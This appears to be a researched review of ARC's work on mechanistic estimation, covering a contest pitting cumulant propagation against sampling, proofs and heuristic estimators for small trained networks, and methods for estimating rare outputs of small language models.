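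Methods that avoided sampling did worse than plain sampling. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* reported a score of about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ for an estimator built on ARC's algorithm. In *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, keenanpepper trained a model on 500,000 random networks to carry the statistics from layer to layer, and scored 1.95 × 10⁻⁶. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reported that switching from propagation to an improved sampler improved the score by a factor of 23.

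| Phase 1 entry | Uses sampled or fixed inputs? | Score | Compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| keenanpepper | No | 1.95 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 times worse |
| Team Puffi, mechanistic entry | No | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 times worse |
| Plain sampling | Yes | 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ | |
| hyojun_kwon | Yes, with propagation to layer 6 | 2.90 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 times better |
| skye_nygaard | Yes | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 times better |
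| Team Puffi, main entry | Yes, with propagation to layer 9 | 9.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.1 times better |

Team Puffi's main entry, whose score comes from the census, also combined the two approaches. It used fixed directions, then corrected the result with a propagated estimate for layer 9. The correction alone reduced the final error by about 18%.

### Why propagation failed at 32 layers

Covariance propagation (the method with K = 2) takes about as much compute as running a Phase 1 network on 512 inputs, which is less than 1% of the budget. Sampling can use the rest of the budget to run more inputs, but propagation can only improve by tracking more statistics, which hardly helped at 32 layers.

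hyojun_kwon ran ARC's own algorithm with K = 3 at different depths. The mean squared error was 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ with 4 layers and 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ with 32, almost 300 times higher. According to the census, the gain from going to third order fell from 46 times at 4 layers to 1.3 times at 32, where the results were also unstable. Each doubling of depth did more damage than the one before, multiplying the error by 3.1, then 7.9, then 11.8. With K = 4 the program ran out of memory, even with 122 gigabytes at 32 layers. Plain sampling with the full Phase 1 budget has an error of 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ at this depth, about 130 times lower than the third-order estimate.

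The explanation in *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* is that the network carries errors forward without damping them. Suppose the estimated mean of a neuron's input is slightly too high. The neuron's ReLU passes on the whole error if the neuron is active on nearly every input, and almost none of it if the neuron is inactive on nearly every input. Deep in these networks, most neurons are close to one of these extremes, in roughly equal numbers, so about half of the total squared error gets through. The next layer's weights have variance 2/n, which on average doubles the squared error that reaches them and so returns it to its earlier size.

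Engineers choose a weight variance of 2/n because it stops signals from fading or exploding as they pass through many ReLU layers. The same choice also preserves an estimator's errors from one layer to the next, and each layer adds new ones.

hyojun_kwon's experiments on the 8-layer warm-up networks show how much these inherited mistakes matter. An extra term that made each individual step about 50 times more accurate changed the final error by less than 1%, because most of the error came from starting each step with the wrong statistics. Replacing only the last layer's estimated means with the true ones cut the error sevenfold.

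Correcting errors layer by layer was also difficult. The census cites measurements by participant jamesrahenry, who found that errors from different layers partly cancel. Correcting one layer can upset this cancellation and make the final estimate worse.

Plain sampling also becomes more accurate with depth. For about the same number of runs, its error was 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ on the 8-layer networks and 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ on the 32-layer ones. The error fell because a deep random ReLU network gives almost the same output for every input, so few samples are needed to estimate the average. A trained network has to give different outputs for different inputs, so sampling's advantage at 32 layers is partly a result of testing on random networks.

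When keenanpepper gave the propagation estimator the true means and covariances at every layer, its error fell to 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, about 18 times lower than the trained model's. Each step is therefore fairly accurate, and the difficulty is keeping the statistics accurate over 32 steps. keenanpepper answered the contest's question with "no, not yet" for width 256 and depth 32.

### Width against depth

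keenanpepper asked whether width or depth decides which method wins, and another participant replied with measurements, publishing the code under the name jamesrahenry. For each width and depth, the participant drew fresh random networks and compared simple covariance propagation with plain sampling at the same cost, which allows a number of samples equal to twice the width. The figures below are the error of propagation divided by the error of sampling, so propagation wins wherever the figure is below 1.

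| Layers | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 24 | 2.70 | 1.20 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 2.68 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 0.78 |

The figures use medians because a few networks have much larger errors than the rest. At 48 layers, the largest sampling error was about 22 times the median. The figures are still rough, and the 95% confidence interval for the Phase 1 shape (width 256, 32 layers) runs from 0.75 to 1.38.

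ARC's conjectured error bound implies that the width at which propagation overtakes sampling grows with the square of the depth. If the two methods tie at width 256 and 32 layers, the rule predicts ties at about 16 layers for width 64, 23 for width 128, 45 for width 512 and 64 for width 1,024. The prediction for width 64 is a little early, and the others are consistent with the measurements in the table.

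If the rule held at 96 layers, the tie would come at a width of about 2,300. This is much more encouraging than the width of about 18,000 obtained by setting the unknown constant in ARC's bound to 1 and assuming the same number of operations. (The figure of 32,000 for ARC's own algorithm is higher because that algorithm takes more operations.) But 96 layers is twice the greatest depth in the table, and the ratios stop rising steadily at the largest depths, which the rule doesn't predict. A tie at width 2,300 would also only mean matching the accuracy of a small sample, about 4,600 inputs. Greater accuracy would require getting a higher-order method to work at 96 layers.

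The table also helps explain Phase 1. Covariance propagation roughly tied with sampling when both used the same amount of compute, but it had no good way to use the rest of the compute budget.

### Phase 2 and the return of cumulant propagation

For Phase 2, the organizers lowered the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64 to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. They still expected 16 layers to be a challenge.

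*Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, is the fullest public account of what followed. 504aldo, a one-person team, ranked around tenth on 10 September. ARC's factorized third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the Phase 2 budget, so 504aldo first rearranged the algebra, which cut this to half the budget without changing the result. 504aldo then found that the main part of the fourth-order correction was nearly proportional to the covariances, with one multiplier per layer. Approximating it this way halved the error and added almost no computation.

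| Method at width 1,024 with 16 layers | Mean squared error | Share of budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% | about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| ARC's covariance propagation example | 3.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.35%, counted as 10% | 3.93 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 504aldo, third order | 4.46 × 10⁻⁸ | 50% | 2.22 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 504aldo, with the fourth-order shortcut | 2.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 49% | 1.11 × 10⁻⁸ |
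| 504aldo, latest version | 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ | 25% | 5.40 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Leading entry on 10 September | 1.71 × 10⁻⁸ | 16% | about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

504aldo's latest version used a quarter of the budget. Sampling with the same quarter would have an error of about 4.8 × 10⁻⁶, more than 200 times higher than 504aldo's. Even with the whole budget, sampling would have an error 56 times higher.

Part of this advantage comes from Strassen's algorithm rather than from cumulants. The latest version uses it to multiply matrices in fewer operations, and a sampler could use it too. Before 504aldo added it, the advantage was about 150 times. Plain sampling is also a weak baseline. The best Phase 1 entry improved on it sevenfold, and if that improvement carried over in full, propagation would still have an advantage of about 20 times on a network with 16.8 million weights.

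In the latest version, about 95% of the computation goes into third-order cumulants, which build up from layer to layer. 504aldo tried dropping some of them, but leaving out those created in even one layer made the final error about four times larger. Compressing the older ones worked only up to a point, after which accuracy fell sharply.

It is debatable whether the result is fully mechanistic. 504aldo fitted the layer multipliers on eight of the public test networks and has no proven explanation for why the fourth-order terms follow the covariances. Using the multipliers on a new network assumes that it resembles those eight. This is safe when the same random process produces every network, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to avoid such assumptions for trained networks. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say that it is less interested in methods that depend heavily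 on sampling or fine-tuned constants.

AI systems did much of the work in the contest. 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments, but the AI model Claude wrote all of the estimator's code. ARC had encouraged the use of AI, partly to find out how well language models could do on a research problem with a clear score.

### Hidden methods and missing results

Most of the leading contestants kept their methods private, which limits what the contest can teach us about the best methods. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that one contestant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than the contestant's own, nearly all of them undocumented. 504aldo also did not know what methods the Phase 2 leaders used. The top entry had a lower error than 504aldo's approach could reach even with exact arithmetic, and its compute use left no obvious room for the older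 third-order cumulants. The leaders may have found a better way to propagate cumulants, or they may have used a different approach.

Some high scores in Phase 1 may have come from programs that recognized the public test networks, which contestants could study, and treated them differently, rather than from good estimation. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed to a submission that used exactly the same number of FLOPs on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones, which was very unlikely to happen by chance. The organizers replied that prizes would depend only on a fresh set of private networks. After a later rescoring, two Phase 1 entries disappeared from the top of the public leaderboard. One had a score of 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹, thousands of times better than plain sampling and beyond what any published method could explain.

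Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and the winners were due on 15 November. As of early December, the organizers don't appear to have published final results for either phase, so the scores above come from public test networks. The Phase 2 scores date from five weeks before the deadline. Overfitting is less of a concern for 504aldo's estimator, because its code is public and its error on other networks from the public dataset was within about 5% of the leaderboard figure.

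### From random networks to trained ones

Random networks are useful for testing estimators because researchers can generate as many as they like and measure the right answers almost exactly. An estimator can't memorize them all, and researchers can measure how its errors are distributed. The experiments show that reasoning from the weights can take far less compute than running the network, even with thousands of neurons and millions of weights. They also reveal problems that any method for trained networks would probably share, such as errors building up over many layers.

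A method that fails on deep random networks could still succeed on trained ones. Training could make a network easier to estimate, for instance by giving it a simple structure that advice can describe, or by damping errors that a random network preserves. Nobody has measured either effect in the contest, where the weights are always random.

Success on random networks is weak evidence that an estimator will work on trained ones, because training can greatly increase the statistics that cumulant propagation ignores. Tests on random weights can't show whether an estimator can handle that increase. The rare-event test also doesn't involve a network that has learned to behave differently in unusual situations.

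The Alignment Research Center itself says that designing good estimators for trained networks is hard "even for tiny models".

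## Small trained networks

Cumulant propagation drops most high-order statistics, and training can make them too large to ignore. In a random layer, the many small effects on a neuron mostly cancel, but gradient descent can set the weights' signs so that these effects add up.

Suppose training sets the weights leaving a very wide hidden layer of GELU neurons so that their weighted sum is almost exactly x₁x₂, the product of two independent standard normal inputs. This sum has mean 0 and variance 1, just like a standard Gaussian, but its higher cumulants keep growing. If the sum then passes through a ReLU, the true average output is 1/π, or 0.318. Adding one correction for each cumulant gives these estimates:

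| Highest cumulant used | Its value | Estimated average output |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 1 | 0.399 |
| Fourth | 6 | 0.299 |
| Sixth | 120 | 0.499 |

The eighth cumulant is 5,040, so going to higher orders doesn't help. An estimator given the fact that the sum is x₁x₂ could calculate the average exactly.

Hilton therefore expects estimators for trained networks to need advice about which high-order statistics to track, since there are far too many to track them all.

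### A trained second layer

ARC's first serious attempt at trained weights used a network much like one with n₀ inputs, a very wide hidden layer and a single output, with one activation function on the hidden layer and another on the output. The first layer's weights stay random, while gradient descent trains the second layer's weights to match a target function. The estimator must do at least as well as sampling for every choice of second-layer weights, on average over the random first layer. ARC also wants a linear-time algorithm that turns a full record of the training run into the advice the estimator receives.

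In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center concentrates on f(x), the weighted sum that enters the final activation function. Its cumulants would give the average output. To find them, ARC approximates f by a polynomial in the inputs and writes the polynomial in Hermite form. The coefficients of degree d fill a table with d dimensions, called a tensor. (ARC had run out of Roman and Greek letters, so it named these tensors after the Hebrew letter shin.)

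For x₁x₂ the only table needed is a 2 × 2 matrix A, with ½ in the two off-diagonal corners and 0 elsewhere. When f has only degree-2 terms like this, its variance and third-order cumulant are

κ₂ = 2 Σ AᵢⱼAⱼᵢ

κ₃ = 8 Σ AᵢⱼAⱼₖAₖᵢ

which come to 1 and 0 for x₁x₂. Each formula links copies of A in a ring through their shared indices. Tables of higher degree have more indices, so their copies can link up in many more patterns, known as tensor networks. In general, a cumulant of f is an infinite sum over such patterns.

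ARC's estimator receives the tables as advice. They fit as long as the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples the estimator has to compete with. ARC believes an algorithm could learn the tables alongside gradient descent. This seems plausible because the first layer never changes. Each hidden neuron contributes fixed tables multiplied by its second-layer weight, so changing that weight has a simple effect on the totals.

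Adding up the tensor networks is the unsolved part. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. For layers that are merely large, ARC was looking for faster ways to evaluate each pattern and for a way to skip patterns that contribute little. A pattern can contribute much only if every tensor in it has a large operator norm, which measures how much the tensor can amplify its inputs. The estimator could therefore skip a pattern as soon as it found a tensor with a small norm.

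ARC reported substantial progress on this sum in 2025 but no solution. It also warned that the finished algorithm might be so complicated that it would run slower than sampling in practice. If gradient descent also trained the first layer, each neuron's tables would change at every step, so keeping the advice up to date would be much harder.

### A network with ten parameters

AlgZoo contains trained networks small enough to study weight by weight, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) trained them on simple algorithmic tasks. Some are transformers and others are recurrent networks, which read their input one number at a time. ARC has spent the longest studying a family of recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

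Each of these networks has a hidden state h, a list of neuron values that starts at zero. After reading the number xₜ, the network updates the list:

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ)

At the end, a third matrix W_oh turns the hidden state into one score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer.

The smallest network in the family has two neurons and reads two numbers, so the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. It has 10 weights and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries on standard normal inputs. ARC also built a perfect version by hand, which shows the mechanism more clearly. After the first number its two neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), whose difference is x₀. After the second number they hold

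ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

The score for position 0 is x₁ − x₀, and the score for position 1 is x₀ − x₁. So when x₁ is larger, position 0 has the higher score, which is correct.

In the trained network the weights only roughly follow this pattern. ARC used their signs and rough sizes to prove that the score for position 1 minus the score for position 0 always has the form

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive but change from one region of the input plane to another. If x₀ and x₁ have opposite signs, this difference has the right sign whatever a₀ and a₁ are. For inputs with the same sign, ARC compared the two coefficients in six regions. In four of them, the larger coefficient was the one that guarantees a correct answer. The other two lie along the line x₀ = x₁, and there the coefficients agree to within about one part in 2,048.

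This small mismatch tilts the network's decision boundary away from the line by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two regions. The two slices between the boundary and the line add up to 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of 2π, so the estimated error rate is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

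ARC also scored the explanation by surprise accounting. Checking the signs of all ten weights and the sizes of four of them took 14 bits, the comparisons in the four regions took 4, and the two near-equalities took about 22. Almost no surprise was left over, so the total was about 40 bits. ARC's standard for full understanding is that the total matches the amount of optimization that went into selecting the weights. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, though it didn't measure the amount of optimization separately.

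Checking regions one by one works only because there are so few. Their number grows exponentially with the number of steps, so in a much deeper network the checks would require far more bits than the weights contain and take longer than sampling.

### Where full understanding stops

The next network that ARC studied closely has 4 neurons and 32 parameters, and takes 3 numbers as input. It is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking every region separately, and estimated the accuracy about as efficiently as sampling does. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the smaller one. ARC also used the analysis to hand-build a version that is right 99.99% of the time.

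ARC then tried a network with 16 neurons that reads 10 numbers, has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time. It found that two of the neurons, numbered 2 and 4, keep track of the largest number so far. Leaving out some small weights, they follow these rules:

new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

new neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

If the network reads 0.5, 1.2 and 0.9, neuron 2 takes the values 0, 0.5 and 1.2, while neuron 4 takes the values 0.5, 0.7 and 0. Their sum is always the largest number so far (or zero if every number has been negative). Neuron 4 is the amount by which the latest number exceeds the previous maximum.

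Neurons 6 and 1 build on this pair to leave out one recent number, find the largest of the rest, and subtract the latest input. Maxima of this kind are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number. ARC built a network by hand that calculates all ten of these maxima with 22 neurons and is right 99% of the time.

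But the trained network has only 16 neurons, and ARC couldn't match most of them to neurons in the hand-built one. Its explanations of five neurons (1, 2, 4, 6 and 7) relied on weights close to zero, but most of the other eleven have dense connections. ARC also ignored its approximation errors, which grow as the neurons' roles become more complex. Most importantly, this work didn't produce an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy, which ARC requires of a complete explanation.

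Sampling is hard to beat even for a network this small. One run of the network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million and give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC says matching this efficiency with a mechanistic estimate would be a major research breakthrough, and has posed it as a public challenge.

Several readers attempted the challenge in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post. One approximated four neurons with a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in those neurons overall, and about 95% in some subsets of inputs. Another reader removed neurons one at a time and found that the network uses all of them, then worked out which ReLUs are active at each step after a large input, which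 reduces the rest of the calculation to matrix multiplication.

When the second reader set every input except the two largest to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%. This made the mechanism easier to see, but it also means the network's mistakes come from the other eight numbers. An account of how the network handles two numbers can't explain why it is wrong 4.7% of the time when given all ten. The readers had also observed many of the patterns by running the network, whereas a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce them from the weights. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate that meets the challenge.

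### Proofs about small networks

Other researchers have tried to use their understanding of a network to prove things about it. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. ARC funded the project.

The transformers attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number's size multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so a number that is larger than another by 5 gets about 480 times as much. Running a network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs proves its exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues wanted shorter proofs that use knowledge of the mechanism to guarantee a minimum accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of operations needed to calculate its bound.

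| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Also avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Also replace two of the network's matrices with simpler ones | 61.0% | 2²¹ |
| The most simplified version | 28.3% | 2²¹ |

The second proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than trying every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The guaranteed accuracy falls quickly in the proofs after that, although the networks are still right 99.9% of the time. Gross and colleagues also found that the bounds were tighter for networks that their simplified description fitted better, even when the proofs were equally long.

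The guarantees weaken because of parts of the network that nobody has explained. A proof has to cover the worst case, which means assuming that all the small unexplained errors add up in the most harmful way. Ten thousand errors of size 0.001 could add up to 10, but if their signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1. In these transformers, a product of three matrices determines most of the attention. Simplifying each matrix caused only a small error, but the worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless.

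Depth makes this worse. *BlockCert* (2025) bounds the error of a network made of blocks by multiplying each block's error by the most that every later block could amplify it. If a network has 20 blocks and each could double an error, the first block's error is multiplied by 2¹⁹, or more than 500,000. For TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, *BlockCert* measures the errors on a set of test prompts and claims no formal guarantee for all inputs.

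Later proofs cover other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that learn to combine permutations of five objects. Two earlier papers had explained these networks in conflicting ways, and neither explanation led to a useful bound on accuracy. With a more complete explanation, Wu and colleagues proved that 45% of their networks are at least 95% accurate, three times faster than by trying every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how a layer of ReLUs helps add numbers on a clock face by approximating an integral, and supports this explanation with a formal proof.

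More recent work has looked for methods that apply to many networks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a general method for turning a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into simpler features, into a proof. The proof's bound depends on the error that arises when several features affect the same neuron, which is again a problem of interactions. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) obtained guarantees about attention in transformers, but only for small changes to a single input.

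Proofs have one clear advantage over ARC's approach. In the method that Wu and colleagues used, a wrong explanation makes the calculated bound less useful but can never raise it above the network's true accuracy. An estimator that assumes its advice is correct has no such guarantee.

### Estimating the errors instead of bounding them

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing the worst case with a heuristic estimate of the typical case. The Alignment Research Center went further, concluding from their results that guarantees by proof won't work for large networks. Keeping a bound tight requires proving that the unexplained parts don't interact harmfully, and it is usually very hard to prove that structure is absent. A heuristic estimator can presume its absence without proof.

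In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) tried this on a transformer of the same design that picks the largest of ten different numbers. The estimator describes each quantity inside the network by ten typical values, one for each tenth of its distribution. To combine two quantities whose relationship is unknown, it treats them as independent, computes the result for all hundred pairs of values, then sorts the results and groups them back into ten. Its final output is an estimate of the average probability that the network assigns to the right answer.

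The estimate was 0.99992 and the true value was 0.99990. This was far closer than the bounds from the shorter proofs, but a guess of 1 would also have been off by only 0.0001. Wu therefore made 100 less accurate copies by adding random noise to the weights. The estimates followed the true values fairly well across these copies but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average.

Sampling would have a smaller error than Wu's estimate after a few hundred runs. When estimating a number between 0 and 1, the typical error from 400 samples is at most 2.5 percentage points, and unlike Wu's error, it keeps shrinking with more runs. Using more than ten values per quantity consistently lowered Wu's estimates, so part of the bias may come from limiting each quantity to ten values. Wu also strongly suspected that the explanation used more bits of surprise than ARC's standard allows.

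### Separating structure from randomness

For larger networks, ARC proposes trying to reuse what it has learned about random networks. Hilton suggests that advice could describe a more structured distribution of weights, chosen so that the trained weights look like a random draw from it.

In the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, a 64 × 64 matrix determines most of the attention. One pattern in this matrix is about 600 times stronger than the next, and two lists of 64 numbers describe it, compared with 4,096 numbers for the whole matrix. An estimator could take the pattern as advice and treat the rest of the matrix as random noise, whereas a proof has to allow for the worst case in the rest. Larger networks probably don't split so neatly into a pattern and noise, and the dense connections in the 432-parameter network already cause this difficulty.

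The Alignment Research Center connects this split to sophistication, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which a given string is a typical member. A random string has very low sophistication because a short program can specify the set of all strings of that length. For a trained network, the program would contain the structure, and the bits needed to pick out the actual weights from the set would look random.

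ARC's idea of using compression as advice makes this more specific. The advice would be a much shorter program that can rebuild the original in time proportional to the original's length. The estimator would first check that it does, so this advice would be partly checkable, unlike most of the advice ARC has considered.

Hilton doesn't think the compression idea works quite as stated. Suppose a network first puts its own weights through a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, and then uses the result to determine its output. The result could have a simple structure even though the weights look completely random. Advice that compresses the weights would not capture that structure, so the estimator might need a compressed description of something calculated from them.

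An algorithm would build the advice during training, starting with the empty advice that suffices for a random network and making a small update after each gradient step. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano described the goal as a single explanation of about a trillion parameters for a trillion-parameter network, though a very specific question might need extra advice about as long as the question itself. He thinks that good explanations for the behaviour of trained networks very likely exist, but in *Returning to ARC* he considers it more likely than not that finding them is much harder than training the network.

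ARC's Mike Winer acknowledged in 2026 that ARC still didn't fully understand any non-trivial example of this. The ten-parameter network doesn't count as one, because people worked out its structure by hand after training.

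## Rare outputs of small language models

A rough estimator can make one simplifying assumption about a trained network instead of searching for a full explanation of it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) tried this on small language models to estimate how often a model gives an output too rare to appear in a sample of the size they allowed. They compared it with methods that search for inputs that produce the rare output.

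The experiment used three transformers, with one, two and four layers. Each has a width of 512, compared with 12,288 for GPT-3. A language model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and these models always output the token with the highest logit. The rare event was that a particular token, picked at random, had the highest logit.

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* uses inputs from eight formally defined distributions that draw the token at each position independently. One produces hexadecimal digits, another random English words, and a third "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation.

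For each distribution, Wu and Hilton chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. An estimator could use about as much compute as 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. In that many runs, a token with probability 10⁻⁵ has a 48% chance of appearing at least once, and a token with probability 10⁻⁹ has a chance of about 1 in 15,000.

The true probabilities came from running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs, which is still a small sample for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a token with probability 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times, so the estimate of its probability has a standard error of about 48%.

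### Searching for inputs that produce the output

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output common, then corrects for the change. If an input x has probability p(x) under the original distribution and q(x) under the new one, each input that produces the rare output counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The average is an unbiased estimate of the rare output's probability under p, as long as q gives every such input nonzero probability.

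Suppose an input has two positions, each filled at random from 1,000 tokens, and the model outputs "tree" only on "oak oak", so the true probability of "tree" is one in a million. If inputs are drawn from a q that gives "oak" probability 1/2 at each position, a quarter of them produce "tree" on average, and each of those is weighted by (1/1,000)²/(1/2)², or four millionths. The expected estimate is a quarter of four millionths, which equals the true probability. With 100 inputs the typical error is 17%, and plain sampling would need about 33 million inputs to match it.

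The method goes wrong when q is too narrow. If the model also outputs "tree" on "pine pine", the true probability is two in a million, but q almost never produces that input, so nearly every estimate is about half the true value. In about one run in 40,000, the hundred inputs include "pine pine", which counts as 4, and the estimate is about 0.04, or 20,000 times too high. The method is still unbiased, but a single run is unreliable.

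Wu and Hilton built two versions of importance sampling. One, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), uses gradients to score each token at each position by how much it would raise the target's logit. It then multiplies the token's original probability by e^(score/T), where a lower temperature T gives the scores more influence. Because ITGIS fills each position independently, it can't concentrate on inputs whose last two tokens match.

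Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole inputs. It samples each input x with probability q(x) proportional to p(x) times e^(logit/T), where p(x) is the input's original probability, the logit is the target's logit on x, and T is a temperature. To draw these samples, it takes a random walk that changes one token at a time. It uses gradients to propose promising replacements, then accepts or rejects each one by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to q(x). Wu and Hilton adapted the method for proposing replacements from an algorithm that finds prompts for jailbreaking chatbots.

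### Extrapolating from activations

Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary random inputs, fits a simple distribution to the resulting activations, and calculates how much of that distribution would lead the model to output the target. It doesn't need to find any input that produces the target.

The simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference, records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit and treats the shortfall as Gaussian. If the shortfall averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, zero is five standard deviations below the average, so the estimated probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

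Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) applies the presumption of independence:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations just before the model converts them to logits.
2. Rescale the activations so that their components are uncorrelated and equally variable.
3. Find the shortest vector in the rescaled space that would make the model output the target, and note its direction.
4. Split each recorded activation into a part along this direction and a remainder.
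5. Treat the two parts as independent, combine every directional part with every remainder, and calculate the share of the n² combinations that produce the target.

Sorting the directional parts makes it possible to count the successes without checking every combination. 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion combinations, which is also the number of random inputs used to determine the true probabilities.

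For example, suppose the target needs an unusual directional part and an unusual remainder, and each occurs on one input in 10,000. A sample of 65,536 inputs would contain six or seven with each part, but probably none with both. QLD can still estimate the joint probability as 10⁻⁸ by multiplying the two probabilities. But uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. If both tend to be extreme on the same inputs, the estimate will be too low, and if one being extreme rules out the other, it will be too high.

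### How the methods scored

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

r − ln(r) − 1

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. (ARC's summary writes the ratio the other way up, but only this version rewards honest estimates.)

Several methods often returned an estimate of zero, which has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b, choosing the constants a, b and c to give the best scores. This correction needs the true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real catastrophe. It also hides poor calibration. An estimator that is always 50 times too high would get a perfect score, because setting a to 1/50 removes the error. The scores therefore measure how well a method distinguishes rarer tokens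 from less rare ones, but are little evidence of whether its raw estimates are the right size.

Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD, and QLD did better than Gaussian Logit Difference, which barely improved on the best constant guess. After the correction, plain sampling amounts to a constant guess, so every other method beat it. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. ARC attributes this to larger models depending more on how tokens interact, which ITGIS ignores.

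This was a weak test of reasoning from structure, because QLD uses only the last layer and learns how the activations there behave by sampling. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk given that October, Hilton (2025) said that ARC hopes for methods that would make much more use of the intermediate layers. Importance sampling may also have room to improve, since ARC didn't try some of the more advanced versions.

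### The same test without the correction

Parulekar and Liu tested ITGIS, MHIS and QLD on the same models and input distributions but scored the raw estimates. Their scoring rule stays finite when an estimate is zero, and it has a setting for how much more heavily it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. Both importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

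They also introduced a method that approaches the rare event in stages. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the final activations and draws a population of samples from it. It then sets a cut-off to discard the samples on which the target is furthest from being the model's output, replaces them with copies of the others, and moves the copies at random while keeping them above the cut-off. It raises the cut-off and repeats until the target is the output. If each of nine stages keeps a tenth of the samples, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁹.

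When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat all three older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, QLD beat the new method because QLD tends to overestimate. Importance sampling's lead in the original experiment therefore seems to have depended partly on the correction, which replaced its zero estimates with a reasonable constant.

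The raw estimates were still poor for individual tokens. Parulekar and Liu report that the spread of errors across tokens was between 0.6 and 3.1 powers of ten, or factors of about 4 to 1,300. The new method's fitted distribution also treats the rescaled components as independent and may include activations that no real input can produce.

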